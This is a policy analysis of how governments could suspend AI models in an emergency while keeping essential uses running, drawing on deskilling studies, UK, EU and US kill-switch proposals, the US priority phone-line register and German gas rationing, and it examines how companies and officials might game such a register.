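Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for age and sex.

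The study does not prove that AI made the doctors less skilful, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed.

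Two other results are also reasons for caution. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. When doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the unaided rate before AI was introduced. A change in the patients or in working conditions could have lowered the second period's rates both with and without AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found these polyps more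 often while they had AI, but their rate after its removal did not differ significantly from their original rate. Some of them did few examinations in the final period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. An emergency suspension would suddenly take doctors from regular AI use to none, so their performance might resemble the Polish results in the first days and the Norwegian results in later weeks.

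Few other studies have tested this directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. Outside medicine, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of how Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 affected programmers, based on 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Experienced programmers slowed slightly on simple tasks such as debugging but were no less productive overall, and less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT. The service was only a few months old at the time, so the ban is weak evidence about programmers who now leave most of their coding to agents.

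Regular practice may not be enough to preserve a manual fallback. In the Polish study, nearly half of the examinations after AI was introduced were unaided, and the detection rate still fell. A hospital would need to measure how well its staff work without AI now, since their results from before they had it may overstate their current ability.

The call centre's $4 million estimate for a day without AI translation also assumes that call handlers can still work smoothly with interpreters. If they were out of practice and the true loss was $10 million, the threshold for stopping translation would be $333 million a day instead of $133 million. If total expected harm were $200 million, officials who relied on the lower estimate would stop a service they should have left running.

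## Who decides, and how users get on the register

Officials need information from both the call centre's manager and Larkfield, the fictional developer, to decide whether emergency translation should stay on. The manager can test how well the staff work with interpreters, and Larkfield can see what attackers are doing with its model. Officials can't leave the decision to either of them, because the manager wants to keep the service and Larkfield doesn't want to lose a customer.

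Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would operate an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. A register raises the further question of who decides which users stay connected.

### Four decisions for different people

In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department alone decided when to suspend the two Claude models and who would get Mythos 5 back. A scheme prepared in advance would involve four separate decisions, and officials would have very different amounts of time for each.

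| Decision | When officials make it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | Months or years before an emergency | Which harms the public most wants to avoid |
| Approving a use | Weeks or months before | How the organisation works and what its fallback can do |
| Ordering a suspension | Within minutes or hours of discovering the danger | Where the danger lies and which switch would stop it |
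| Granting a late exemption | Within hours, while the suspension is in force | What the user would lose and what risk its connection adds |

Six kinds of body could make these decisions, and each has a serious weakness.

| Body | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators | Know hospitals or banks well but AI less well | Usually slow | May favour their own sector | To the legislature and courts |
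| Central AI or security agency | Knows the model and the attack but not the users | Fast, with staff on duty at all hours | May put security ahead of keeping services running | Weak if it can keep its reasons secret |
| Emergency managers | Used to comparing needs across sectors, but have little AI expertise | Fast | Have few ties to AI companies | To a minister or governor |
| Ministers | Depend on advisers | Fast | Open to lobbying | To parliament and voters |
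| Courts | Depend on evidence from both sides | Usually days or longer | Strong | Give public reasons, subject to appeal |
| Developers | Know their accounts and models best | Fastest | Weak, because a suspension costs them money | Mainly to shareholders and customers |

Developers' knowledge is hard to replace. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, deals with the same problem. Under the law, companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and government bodies check it. For a register, Larkfield could likewise supply the account details and its estimate of the danger, and officials could check both before deciding.

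Sector regulators are the natural choice for judging individual uses, but they would need a common limit. If health officials gave top priority to 60 uses of Larkfield's model and financial officials gave top priority to another 200, Larkfield would have 260 top-priority uses and no way to choose among them. A legislature or central agency would have to decide beforehand how to weigh harms in different sectors, such as a delayed ambulance and a delayed payment.

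In one workable division, the legislature would set the criteria, sector regulators would propose uses, and a central agency would approve them and keep the register. A minister or the head of the agency would order suspensions, a duty team of emergency managers would handle late exemptions, and courts would review the decisions afterwards. Only the official ordering the suspension and the duty team would have to act during the first hours, which limits the risk of so many bodies getting in each other's way. If the two disagreed about a connection, it should probably stay closed until they settled the matter, because a single open connection may be enough to sustain the danger.

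### Who would hold the power to order a shutdown

Most current proposals deal with the shutdown order itself. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue one, and Britain has considered giving ministers a similar power.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it, with supporters in several parties. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this had created a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons within seven days. Data centres would have to rehearse shutdowns and complete a review before restarting. If the minister stepped in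 to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

The amendment would not protect a hospital that relied on the system. In fact, having hospitals as customers could make a system subject to shutdown, because the power would cover any AI system available either to a large number of people or to providers of essential services. Large-scale disruption to essential services is one of the risks that could justify an order, so a minister would have good reason to ask whether the order itself would cause such disruption, but no duty to do so.

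The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by June 3. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government rejected the idea in September. The article quotes an objection that the most dangerous systems would still come from the United States. A few days earlier, Figueiredo (2026) had reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were open to narrower measures against national security risks.

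The government had meanwhile proposed a different power in the same bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out this power to issue "vendor-related directions" to the user of a product rather than its supplier. A minister could order a power company to disconnect an AI agent from its control systems while a hospital kept using the same model. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the minister would normally have to consult the user and the supplier first. Of the British proposals, this one is closer to staged suspension.

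It would work only for organisations that ministers had already specified in regulations. In urgent cases they could add more without waiting for Parliament, but the addition would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it. The definitions are broad, covering any activity the minister considers essential to the economy or daily life, and any goods or services without which that activity "would be at risk of disruption". The pandemic lists grew through supply chains in the same way, but organisations listed here would have to obey orders and would not be guaranteed service.

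In the EU, a central regulator, the European Commission, can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it under Article 93 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and make the developer's commitments binding. This process may suit a danger that develops over weeks. The article does not rank the customers who would lose the model.

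California may involve its emergency managers. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified procedures for carrying one out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which deals with earthquakes and wildfires. A proposed ballot measure would instead create an AI commission that could issue emergency orders, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Fees and annual charges would help pay for the commission, which could make it rely less on the state budget and more on the industry it regulates.

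All these powers let officials stop or restrict AI, but a register also needs someone who can make a developer keep serving the listed users. An opinion article published by IAPP reviewed the American laws that officials might have used in June. It found the Defense Production Act a poor fit for withdrawing a model, because the act mainly lets the government tell companies which defence-related orders to fill first. That power might be more useful for keeping a service running, if a court accepted that a hospital's AI translation was related to national defence.

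### Whether the developer should get a warning

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Maldonado argues that a company should receive written notice, time to respond and fix the problem, and a right of appeal. Under this approach, the government should have shown Anthropic the jailbreak in confidence in June and set a deadline for repairing the safeguards. If that failed, officials could have restricted the dangerous behaviour or limited access to vetted users. Maldonado would reserve a global shutdown for cases with a credible risk of catastrophe.

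A warning would help users as well as the developer. If Larkfield had three days to repair its model, the call centre could use them to book interpreters. But attackers could also exploit the flaw during those three days. The case for a warning is therefore strong when only a few researchers know about a flaw, and weak once the method for exploiting it is circulating online.

Maldonado also wants the government to show that a dangerous ability is not already available from foreign models or from models whose weights anyone can download. If it is already available, withdrawing one American product would deprive its users of a service without hindering criminals much. This is a sensible test for misuse, but it would be irrelevant if the model itself were trying to escape control.

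Finally, Maldonado points out that people who defend computer networks need the same abilities as attackers, and proposes exemptions for legitimate research by universities, small businesses and developers of small language models. These exemptions only loosely match that need. A university laboratory would qualify, but a large hospital group's security team might not, even if it was repairing a flaw that attackers were already using. Exempting defenders based on the systems they defend would protect the public better.

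### How the American register of priority phone lines works

The United States already has a register of essential communications, the Telecommunications Service Priority programme. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created it in 1988, and CISA now runs it. When lines fail, phone companies have to repair the registered ones first. Customers have to apply for this priority before their line fails.

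Governments at every level, companies and non-governmental organisations can apply (CISA, 2023). Anyone outside the federal government needs a federal agency to sponsor the request and confirm that the telecommunications line supports national security or emergency work. Under the FCC's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) System for National Security Emergency Preparedness (NSEP)*, an applicant that cannot find a sponsor can apply directly if it documents its attempts and the reasons for each refusal.

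Each line receives a repair priority from 1, the highest, to 5. The category of work normally limits how high it can go.

| Category | Examples | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| National security leadership | The president's communications, warning of a catastrophic attack | 1 |
| National security posture | Military command, diplomacy | 2 to 5 |
| Public health, safety and order | Hospitals, police, public utilities, air traffic control | 3 to 5 |
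| Public welfare and the economy | Food distribution, monetary and credit systems | 4 or 5 |

These ceilings would solve the problem of Larkfield's 260 top-priority uses, because a bank's line cannot normally rank above level 4, however strongly its regulator argues. But they are crude, because a payment system whose failure would leave millions of people unable to buy food ranks below many police lines.

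The level also depends on how well the applicant looks after its own equipment, for instance by keeping spares, according to CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Service Vendor Guide* (2025). This rewards preparation, but a score for lack of a substitute discourages it, because a hospital that pays for a good fallback becomes less likely to qualify.

CISA gives each line its own code, such as TSP0A2M6C-03. The last two characters mean the line has no installation priority and level 3 repair priority. The customer sends the code to its phone company, which must pass it on to every subcontractor. Within 45 days of completing the order, the phone company confirms the details to CISA. The translation company could pass a similar code to Larkfield, which would then know that one of its connections served an emergency call centre.

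The government charges nothing, but phone companies usually charge a set-up fee and a monthly fee for each line, according to CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The fees may discourage organisations from registering lines they don't need, but they may also discourage a poor rural clinic. Customers cannot buy higher priority through a private contract, because phone companies must repair registered lines first, even if this breaks a promise to someone else, as CISA explains.

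CISA aims to process requests for repair priority within 10 working days and allows itself up to 30 days to issue a code. If a hospital had applied on the evening Fable 5 went offline and CISA had taken the full 10 days, the answer would have arrived only a few days before the model came back.

Registered users must justify their priority again every three years. If a user doesn't reply, CISA sends a reminder after 30 days and a letter to the head of the organisation 10 working days later. After another 10 working days, CISA can tell the phone company to remove the priority. Until then the code stays valid, even though CISA's database marks it as expired. This protects a hospital that overlooks a letter, and a closed clinic does little harm by keeping its priority for two more months. An outdated AI entry would be more dangerous, because it could leave a connection open to a model that officials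 were trying to shut down.

### Where the comparison with phone lines breaks down

Phone companies must offer priority for traditional voice calls but can choose whether to offer it for data. The programme covers the line but not the service at the other end, so a hospital could have its internet connection repaired first and then find that the AI model it wanted to use was switched off.

Repairing one line first rarely endangers anyone else, but keeping an AI connection open might. Some of the programme's rules would still be useful for sharing a scarce fallback service. If a phone company has no spare capacity, it can disconnect some customers without their consent to make room for others. It disconnects unregistered lines first, then registered ones from lowest priority to highest. It must try to tell the disconnected customers why they have lost service and for how long, and it must keep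 a reasonable number of lines available to the public. If Larkfield's customers all arrived at once, a rival developer could follow the same order.

Users of the phone programme can appeal against a refusal or a low priority, first to the Department of Homeland Security and then to the FCC. They have 30 days to file each appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act and Sobel's amendment provide for challenges only by the companies that receive the orders. Thirty days would be far too long during a shutdown, but reasonable for a call centre that officials had refused to register months earlier.

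### What a register entry would contain

An AI entry would need more detail than a phone code, because officials have to judge the connection's risk as well as its value. The entry below is for the invented call centre.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Translating emergency calls at one regional centre |
| Contacts | Duty managers at the call centre, the translation company and Larkfield, available at any hour |
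| Model | Larkfield, version 4 |
| Identifier | One access key that carries only this centre's requests |
| Permissions during a suspension | Translation only, with no internet access and no ability to run code |
| Harm if it stops | Delayed or misdirected ambulances, beginning within an hour |
| Fallback | Telephone interpreters after several minutes, tested in September |
| Sponsor | The regulator of emergency services |
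| Expiry | After one year, or earlier if the model, supplier or fallback changes |

No single organisation could complete this entry. The call centre knows its fallback, and the translation company knows which model it uses and which key it sends requests with. Larkfield would have to confirm that the key exists and that it can keep that key working while turning off the rest.

The early expiry keeps the entry from outlasting a change of model or supplier. The phone programme similarly requires a customer that changes provider to cancel its codes and request new ones. Larkfield could also report any registered key that was no longer being used.

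### How late exemptions could work

Some essential uses would still be missing from the register when an emergency began. The phone programme has a fast route for urgent new lines, which get the special level E. Phone companies must install them as soon as possible, without waiting to verify the request. If a customer can reach neither the FCC nor the Department of Homeland Security, the company may accept the request without a code. The priority ends after 30 days unless officials extend it.

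Approving a request before checking it is safe when the worst result is an unnecessary phone line. In an AI shutdown, however, a criminal could pose as a hospital to get access, so the duty team could first phone the hospital's usual regulator and ask it to vouch for the request. Larkfield could then open a connection with few permissions, which would close after two or three days unless the team renewed it.

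The regulators could also shorten the queue by rejecting requests for clearly non-essential uses. Suppose 2,400 organisations ask for late exemptions, and the duty team has 20 officials who can each decide 12 cases a day. The team would need 10 days to decide them all. If the regulators first rejected three quarters of the requests, the team could decide the other 600 in two and a half days. That is still too slow for a call centre, so the team would have to start with the uses whose loss would cause harm soonest.

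### What officials should keep secret

A complete public register would help attackers by showing them which accounts stay open during a shutdown and which organisations would suffer most if someone disabled their AI.

Governments already keep similar information confidential. The FCC's rules forbid phone companies from sharing details of registered lines with anyone who has no need to know them or might use them to compete. If someone tries to force a company to disclose the details, the company must tell the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security. Under California's SB 53, the state's public records law doesn't cover the reports of serious AI incidents that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services.

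But secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect, as with the Commerce Department's unpublished list in June. The British government tries to balance the two concerns in its proposal for vendor-related directions. Ministers would have to publish a notice of each direction, naming the recipient and summarising the reasons, but could leave out anything that would endanger national security or unreasonably harm someone's business. They would also report every year on how many directions they had given and to what kinds of services. Because ministers would decide what to leave out, the notice would be a weak check on a minister who wanted to hide something.

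Some parts of a register need more protection than others. Publishing a major hospital's name reveals little, because everyone already knows the hospital is important. Its access key and the state of its fallback are much more sensitive, because the key helps an attacker get in and the state of the fallback shows where an attack would do the most harm. Officials could publish the criteria and the number of approved uses in each sector, and tell each applicant its own result. Larkfield would need its own customers' keys but not the reasons behind each entry. An auditor or a legislative committee with security clearance could read the whole register and check whether similar organisations were treated similarly.

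Officials would also need a copy of the register they could read offline. If the emergency was a cyberattack, the attackers might begin by trying to delete or alter the register.

### When another country controls the switch

Neither a British register nor an EU label could have kept Fable 5 running in June. According to IAPP, allied governments had no advance notice of the American order. The order was also poorly targeted, since it covered a French engineer defending a power network but not an American criminal.

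The phone programme has the same limit. For an international line, its priority applies only from the American end to an imaginary midpoint, and the customer needs a separate arrangement for the rest. But foreign governments can apply for priority on the American part if a federal agency sponsors them. An AI register could work similarly. Britain's health department could propose a hospital's use to American officials, who would add the hospital's key to the list that Larkfield must protect.

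Such an arrangement would depend on good relations between the two governments. During a trade dispute, the American government could remove the hospital from the register or refuse to renew its entry. A treaty could make that harder, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on a promise that another country's government could suddenly break.

Britain's proposed vendor-related directions would apply even if the supplier was abroad, because they bind the British user. They could make a hospital stop using an American model but could not make the developer keep supplying it, so the remedy for a lost supply is a fallback in Britain. ITPro's article argues that Britain also needs to reduce its reliance on foreign technology, and one House of Lords amendment would require the government to publish a strategy for managing it.

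Maldonado expects buyers to respond to the June order by spreading their work across several suppliers, and thinks the order will help Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. No American official can switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own computers. But if that model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't withdraw or repair it either, so the hospital would be responsible for learning of the fault and fixing it.

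The same problem can arise inside one country. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an emergency order from California could cut off a hospital in Ohio whose regulator had no part in the decision. A state that wanted this power could agree to recognise other states' registers. If it had no time to consult the other states, it could at least warn their emergency managers when it issued the order. Even an hour's notice would let a call centre bring in interpreters before its AI translation stopped.

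## How companies could game the designation

A phone company gains little when a hospital's line joins the American priority list, which only determines the order in which the company repairs faults. An AI developer could gain much more from a register of essential uses, because a protected service would keep earning money during a suspension.

No government is known to run such a scheme for AI, so any account of how companies would game one is a prediction. The evidence comes from how companies have behaved when governments offered other benefits or imposed other labels.

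### Making a use look more important

The simplest way to game the designation is to exaggerate the harm an interruption would cause. Larkfield, the invented developer, could start with a true story about the electricity network company using the coding agent to repair control software during a blackout. It could then assume that every customer faces a similar emergency, that no programmer can work without the agent, and that nobody makes up the lost work later.

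Suppose officials need to remove at least 55 percent of the risk in the earlier Larkfield example. With accurate figures, they would stop consumer chat and the coding agent, which would remove 80 percent of the risk and cost the public $14 million a day. If Larkfield claimed that stopping the agent would cost $60 million a day instead of $12 million, officials would leave it running, even though the criminals were using it, and stop chat, grid planning and fraud screening. That would remove only 57 percent of the risk and cost the public $23 million a day.

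Officials can overestimate harm even when no company misleads them. In 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, assessed what would happen if the insurer MetLife got into serious financial trouble. It added up what other firms had at stake, including $30.6 billion in securities, but did not estimate how much they would lose. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, federal judge Collyer (2016) objected that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". A list of every hospital that uses Larkfield's model would have the same weakness, because it would not show how many patients a shutdown would harm.

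Larkfield could also bundle ordinary products with an essential one. It might sell the call centre a public safety package that combines translation with a general chatbot and a tool for writing press releases, all on one access key. Officials would then have to keep all three running to preserve translation. Larkfield might have an innocent reason for the package, since many customers prefer a single contract.

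ChatGPT shows how hard it can be to separate the parts of an AI product. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on the largest online services. The Commission based this on the search function's 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. But it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the decision does not appear to separate search from the other functions. If a similar designation protected services from a shutdown, one important function could protect the whole product.

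During a shutdown, customers could send ordinary requests through a protected account. Suppose the bank's fraud screening stays on, and 500 programmers who have lost the coding agent start using the same key. If each made 20 requests a day, they would add 10,000 to the usual 200,000, and Larkfield might mistake the 5 percent rise for a busy shopping day. Larkfield could stop them by limiting the key to fraud checks. A similar limit would not stop the translation company from mixing hotel requests with the call centre's, because both are translations. Larkfield would also have little reason to look for the hotel requests if it charged by the request.

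The pandemic waivers offer some support for these predictions, since Pennsylvania's pet groomers won approval by mentioning that they also sold pet food. But the groomers only had to persuade an official who was reading thousands of forms. A company that disguised its AI traffic would leave a record on the developer's servers, which might deter some companies.

### Making a service hard to replace

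A supplier can also strengthen its case by leaving customers without substitutes. Larkfield could store the bank's results in a format that only its software can read, or offer a discount to customers that shut down their older systems. After a few years, the bank might have no staff who remembered how the old fraud software worked.

Gaming the designation could make a service much harder to shut down. In the earlier example, the threshold for stopping emergency translation was $133 million of expected harm a day with interpreters on standby and $667 million without them. If a discount from Larkfield persuaded the call centre to cancel its interpreters, translation would be no more useful than before, but the expected harm would have to be five times as great to justify stopping it.

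It would be difficult to prove that Larkfield intended this, because custom features and long contracts often make a product better or cheaper, and customers choose them willingly. An official can see that the bank has no fallback but may not know whether Larkfield planned it, the bank wanted to save money, or nobody thought about it.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

A developer could also spread its service through so many public offices that shutting it down seemed unthinkable, even if none of the uses was essential. The U.S. government's purchases of AI show how quickly a service can spread when it is almost free.

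On August 6, 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to the whole federal executive branch for $1 per agency for a year, according to its *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reports that the government's earlier contract price was $191 per user, at which an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million.

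OpenAI presented the offer as part of carrying out the Trump administration's AI policy. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, wanted to speed up the adoption of AI and announced the deal in those terms (GSA, 2025). GSA later explained that agencies had wanted to try new tools before starting a lengthy purchase.

A second agreement was due to take effect on October 1, 2026. It gives agencies a 50 percent discount on ChatGPT use for 27 months, and state, local and tribal governments can use it too. By then the government's agreements with AI companies had expanded access to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, according to GSA.

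These offers could make agencies dependent on ChatGPT whether or not OpenAI intended it. Companies often give away a trial to win paying customers, and the move from $1 to half price fits that explanation. It would also fit a plan to become indispensable, so we can't infer the motive from the price alone. The second agreement is fairly easy to leave, because agencies pay only for what they use and have no minimum order. Leaving may still be hard for an office that has rebuilt its work around ChatGPT.

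Access is also a poor measure of reliance. An employee who occasionally asks ChatGPT to shorten an email counts towards the 3.5 million, but could easily do without it. Wide government use did not prevent the federal ban on Anthropic in February 2026, but the Pentagon kept postponing its deadline for removal. Dependence may therefore be more likely to delay a removal than to prevent one, although officials in that dispute were not facing an emergency in which delay could lead to deaths.

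### The dispute over a federal backstop

Three months after the $1 offer, remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised a similar suspicion. On November 5, 2025, she suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for AI infrastructure. Common Dreams reported that when an interviewer asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment", she replied "Exactly". Hours later she said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and that she had meant that government and the private sector both needed to help build industrial capacity.

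OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

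Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that OpenAI might be following a "deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy, so that the government would have to rescue it. She cited the company's $13.5 billion loss in the first half of 2025 and its debt-funded investments.

Warren also cited a letter that OpenAI sent to the White House on October 27. In it, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would help OpenAI directly. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of supplies such as transformers and cables. Warren described the second request as possible support for OpenAI's own data centres, which goes further than the letter. OpenAI would still benefit if its suppliers could expand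 more cheaply.

None of this shows that OpenAI wanted to become too important to fail. A financial rescue would also differ from an exemption, because the government could keep a company solvent while switching off its most dangerous model. But if the government guaranteed a developer's loans, a long shutdown might leave taxpayers with the debt, giving officials a financial reason to delay shutting down its models.

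### Lobbying over the criteria

Lehane's letter is clearer evidence that developers try to shape policy, which they are entitled to do. Lehane urged federal agencies to adopt AI as a matter of national security. He also asked regulators to speed up grid connections for large customers that can use less electricity when power is short, noting that OpenAI had designed its data centres to do so. Companies may therefore volunteer for interruptions if they get something valuable in return.

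Companies might gain the most by lobbying over how an AI register combines scores. In the earlier example, Larkfield's coding agent ranked above emergency translation only when officials multiplied the scores, and a minimum severity score excluded the agent. Without falsifying any scores or requesting an exemption for its agent, Larkfield could argue for multiplication and against a minimum, perhaps by stressing how many people depend on working software.

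Judging by the pandemic lists, clear criteria might leave less room for favouritism. But detailed criteria would also give lobbyists more to argue about while officials were writing them.

### Companies that fought off a label

Companies often make the opposite argument when a label brings burdens. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can put a financial company that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, if the company's distress could threaten the financial system. The council designated MetLife in December 2014 by nine votes to one, after 12 meetings with the company and more than 21,000 pages of submissions.

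MetLife sued, arguing that the designation would cost it billions of dollars. Collyer cancelled the designation in 2016 because the council had departed from two of its own published standards without admitting it and had refused to consider the cost to MetLife. The government appealed but later dropped the case.

MetLife also changed how it described itself. In 2000, when it wanted financial holding company status, its lawyers told the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial work. When it later fought the designation, it argued that its foreign insurance business did not count as financial, which would have made the company ineligible for designation. Collyer rejected that argument. The two statements concerned different legal questions, so neither was necessarily dishonest, but each suited what MetLife wanted at the time.

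GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, changed its business instead. When the council designated it in 2013, it provided finance to 57 million American consumers. By 2016 it had cut its assets by more than half, become less reliant on short-term borrowing and stopped lending to consumers and small businesses in the United States. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) therefore lifted the designation.

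GE said it wanted to end the designation, but GE (2015) also said that large finance businesses were struggling to earn acceptable returns and that it wanted to concentrate on industry. It had already cut GE Capital's net investments from $538 billion in 2008 to $363 billion at the end of 2014, and that decline began well before the designation, so the label was probably only one of several causes of GE Capital's shrinking. Even so, because the label was burdensome, GE Capital had a reason to become less important to the financial system. If the label had instead protected it from a shutdown, it would have had a reason to keep its 57 million customers.

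The Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission counted more than 83 million for Zalando, a German online fashion shop, but the company put the number at about 30 million. It based that figure on the share of its sales that came from outside sellers, because its own direct sales did not count as a platform under the law. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count all of Zalando's visitors, because the company could not tell which of them had seen outside sellers' products (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). Zalando's further appeal was still pending in October 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

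That ruling makes sense when a label brings duties, because it stops a company from escaping them by keeping poor records. The same rule would be harmful on a register of protected uses. A developer that could not separate its essential users from the rest would have all 83 million counted as essential, while a more careful rival that counted 30 million essential users would get less protection.

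But companies don't always resist such labels. AI companies have reportedly shown interest in joining the EU's supervision of technology suppliers to banks, perhaps because it would reassure customers. ChatGPT's figure of 159.1 million came from OpenAI itself, as PPC Land points out, and was more than three times the threshold. The three disputes show only that some large companies will fight a burdensome label, and that officials should expect a company's account of its own importance to depend partly on how the label would affect it.

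### Why Germany would not rank its gas users

In 2022, as Russia reduced its gas deliveries, German companies wanted to know who would lose gas first. Clean Energy Wire reported that Germany's energy industry association called for a priority list. The glass, steel, pharmaceutical and chemical industries publicly sought special consideration. Malay Mail (2022) reported that the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, was receiving letters from "virtually all sectors", although it had no application procedure.

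Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2022), declined to prepare a fixed order for shutting off gas users. It explained in March that each decision would depend on the weather, the amount of gas in storage, demand elsewhere in Europe and how much users had already saved. It understood why companies wanted certainty but thought no abstract ranking could deal with that complexity. Its president, Klaus Müller, said in an interview cited by Clean Energy Wire that some shortages might even require the agency to cut off many small, energy-intensive users almost completely because they needed little notice.

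The regulator collected data instead of drawing up a ranking. It started with the network operators in April, then surveyed users whose connections could carry at least 10 megawatt-hours of gas an hour. In October it opened an online platform to keep the information current. In a shortage, it planned to forecast the shortfall nine days ahead and weigh the economic, environmental and social effects of each cut, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.

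Germany did give households and hospitals special protection, and Müller made clear that swimming pools and chocolate biscuits would not get it. "We can't classify every business as systemically important," he said in an interview reported in Reuters' *German regulator hints at gas rationing priorities* (2022). Companies therefore knew roughly who ranked highest and lowest, but the regulator put off ranking the rest until it knew what kind of shortage it faced.

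The risk of gaming is a good argument against publishing a complete suspension order for AI. Every supplier could use a public ranking to work out which claim could move it up the list. If the cut-off were 100,000 affected people, a supplier with 60,000 would have an obvious reason to combine two products into one entry. A fixed order would also have been wrong in the Larkfield example, where emergency translation moved from last place to second when attackers took over the call centre's account.

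The German case doesn't prove that avoiding a ranking prevents gaming. The regulator cited complexity as its reason for avoiding one, and companies kept lobbying anyway. Germany also never had to ration gas, so nobody knows whether the regulator's decisions would have been fast or fair. Officials in an AI emergency are unlikely to have a nine-day forecast. An official with only a few hours could not assess thousands of users individually and would need a short list of uses to stop last, as Germany had for gas.

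### Gaming by user organisations

Most of the German companies that wanted priority were gas users. User organisations on an AI register could also exaggerate how much they need a service. A hospital manager might overstate the danger of losing it out of fear for patients, while a bank might do so to avoid paying for a fallback.

Companies could also game a rule that cut everyone's use by the same percentage. The Bundesnetzagentur prepared an order that would do this to larger gas users, as one option among several. Suppose two factories each used 100 units of gas, and one had already saved 20. A 25 percent cut from current use would leave the factory that had saved with 60 units and the other with 75. The regulator decided to take earlier savings into account, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German grid regulator to take into account company saving efforts*. If officials limited AI users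 to a percentage of their recent requests, an organisation that expected a suspension could raise its allowance by sending thousands of pointless requests beforehand.

Germany's main industry federation supported an auction-style system that would pay companies to use less gas. *Fearing Russian cutoff, German industry braces for gas rations race* quotes an objection from the chief economist of a group representing smaller firms: "To auction gas rights is not fair." An auction makes exaggeration expensive, because a company has to back its claim with money. But an auction for places on an AI register would favour the bank over the call centre, because the people who rely on the call centre can't bid.

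### When the government has a favourite

Officials can game a designation too. Freshfields (2022) explained that in a gas emergency, the German regulator would have had to follow the economy ministry's instructions, so the ministry could have decided who lost gas first. That does not mean the ministry planned to favour anyone. But a ministry with the same power over AI could protect a national champion by writing criteria that describe the company's products, or it could leave a rival's customers off the register.

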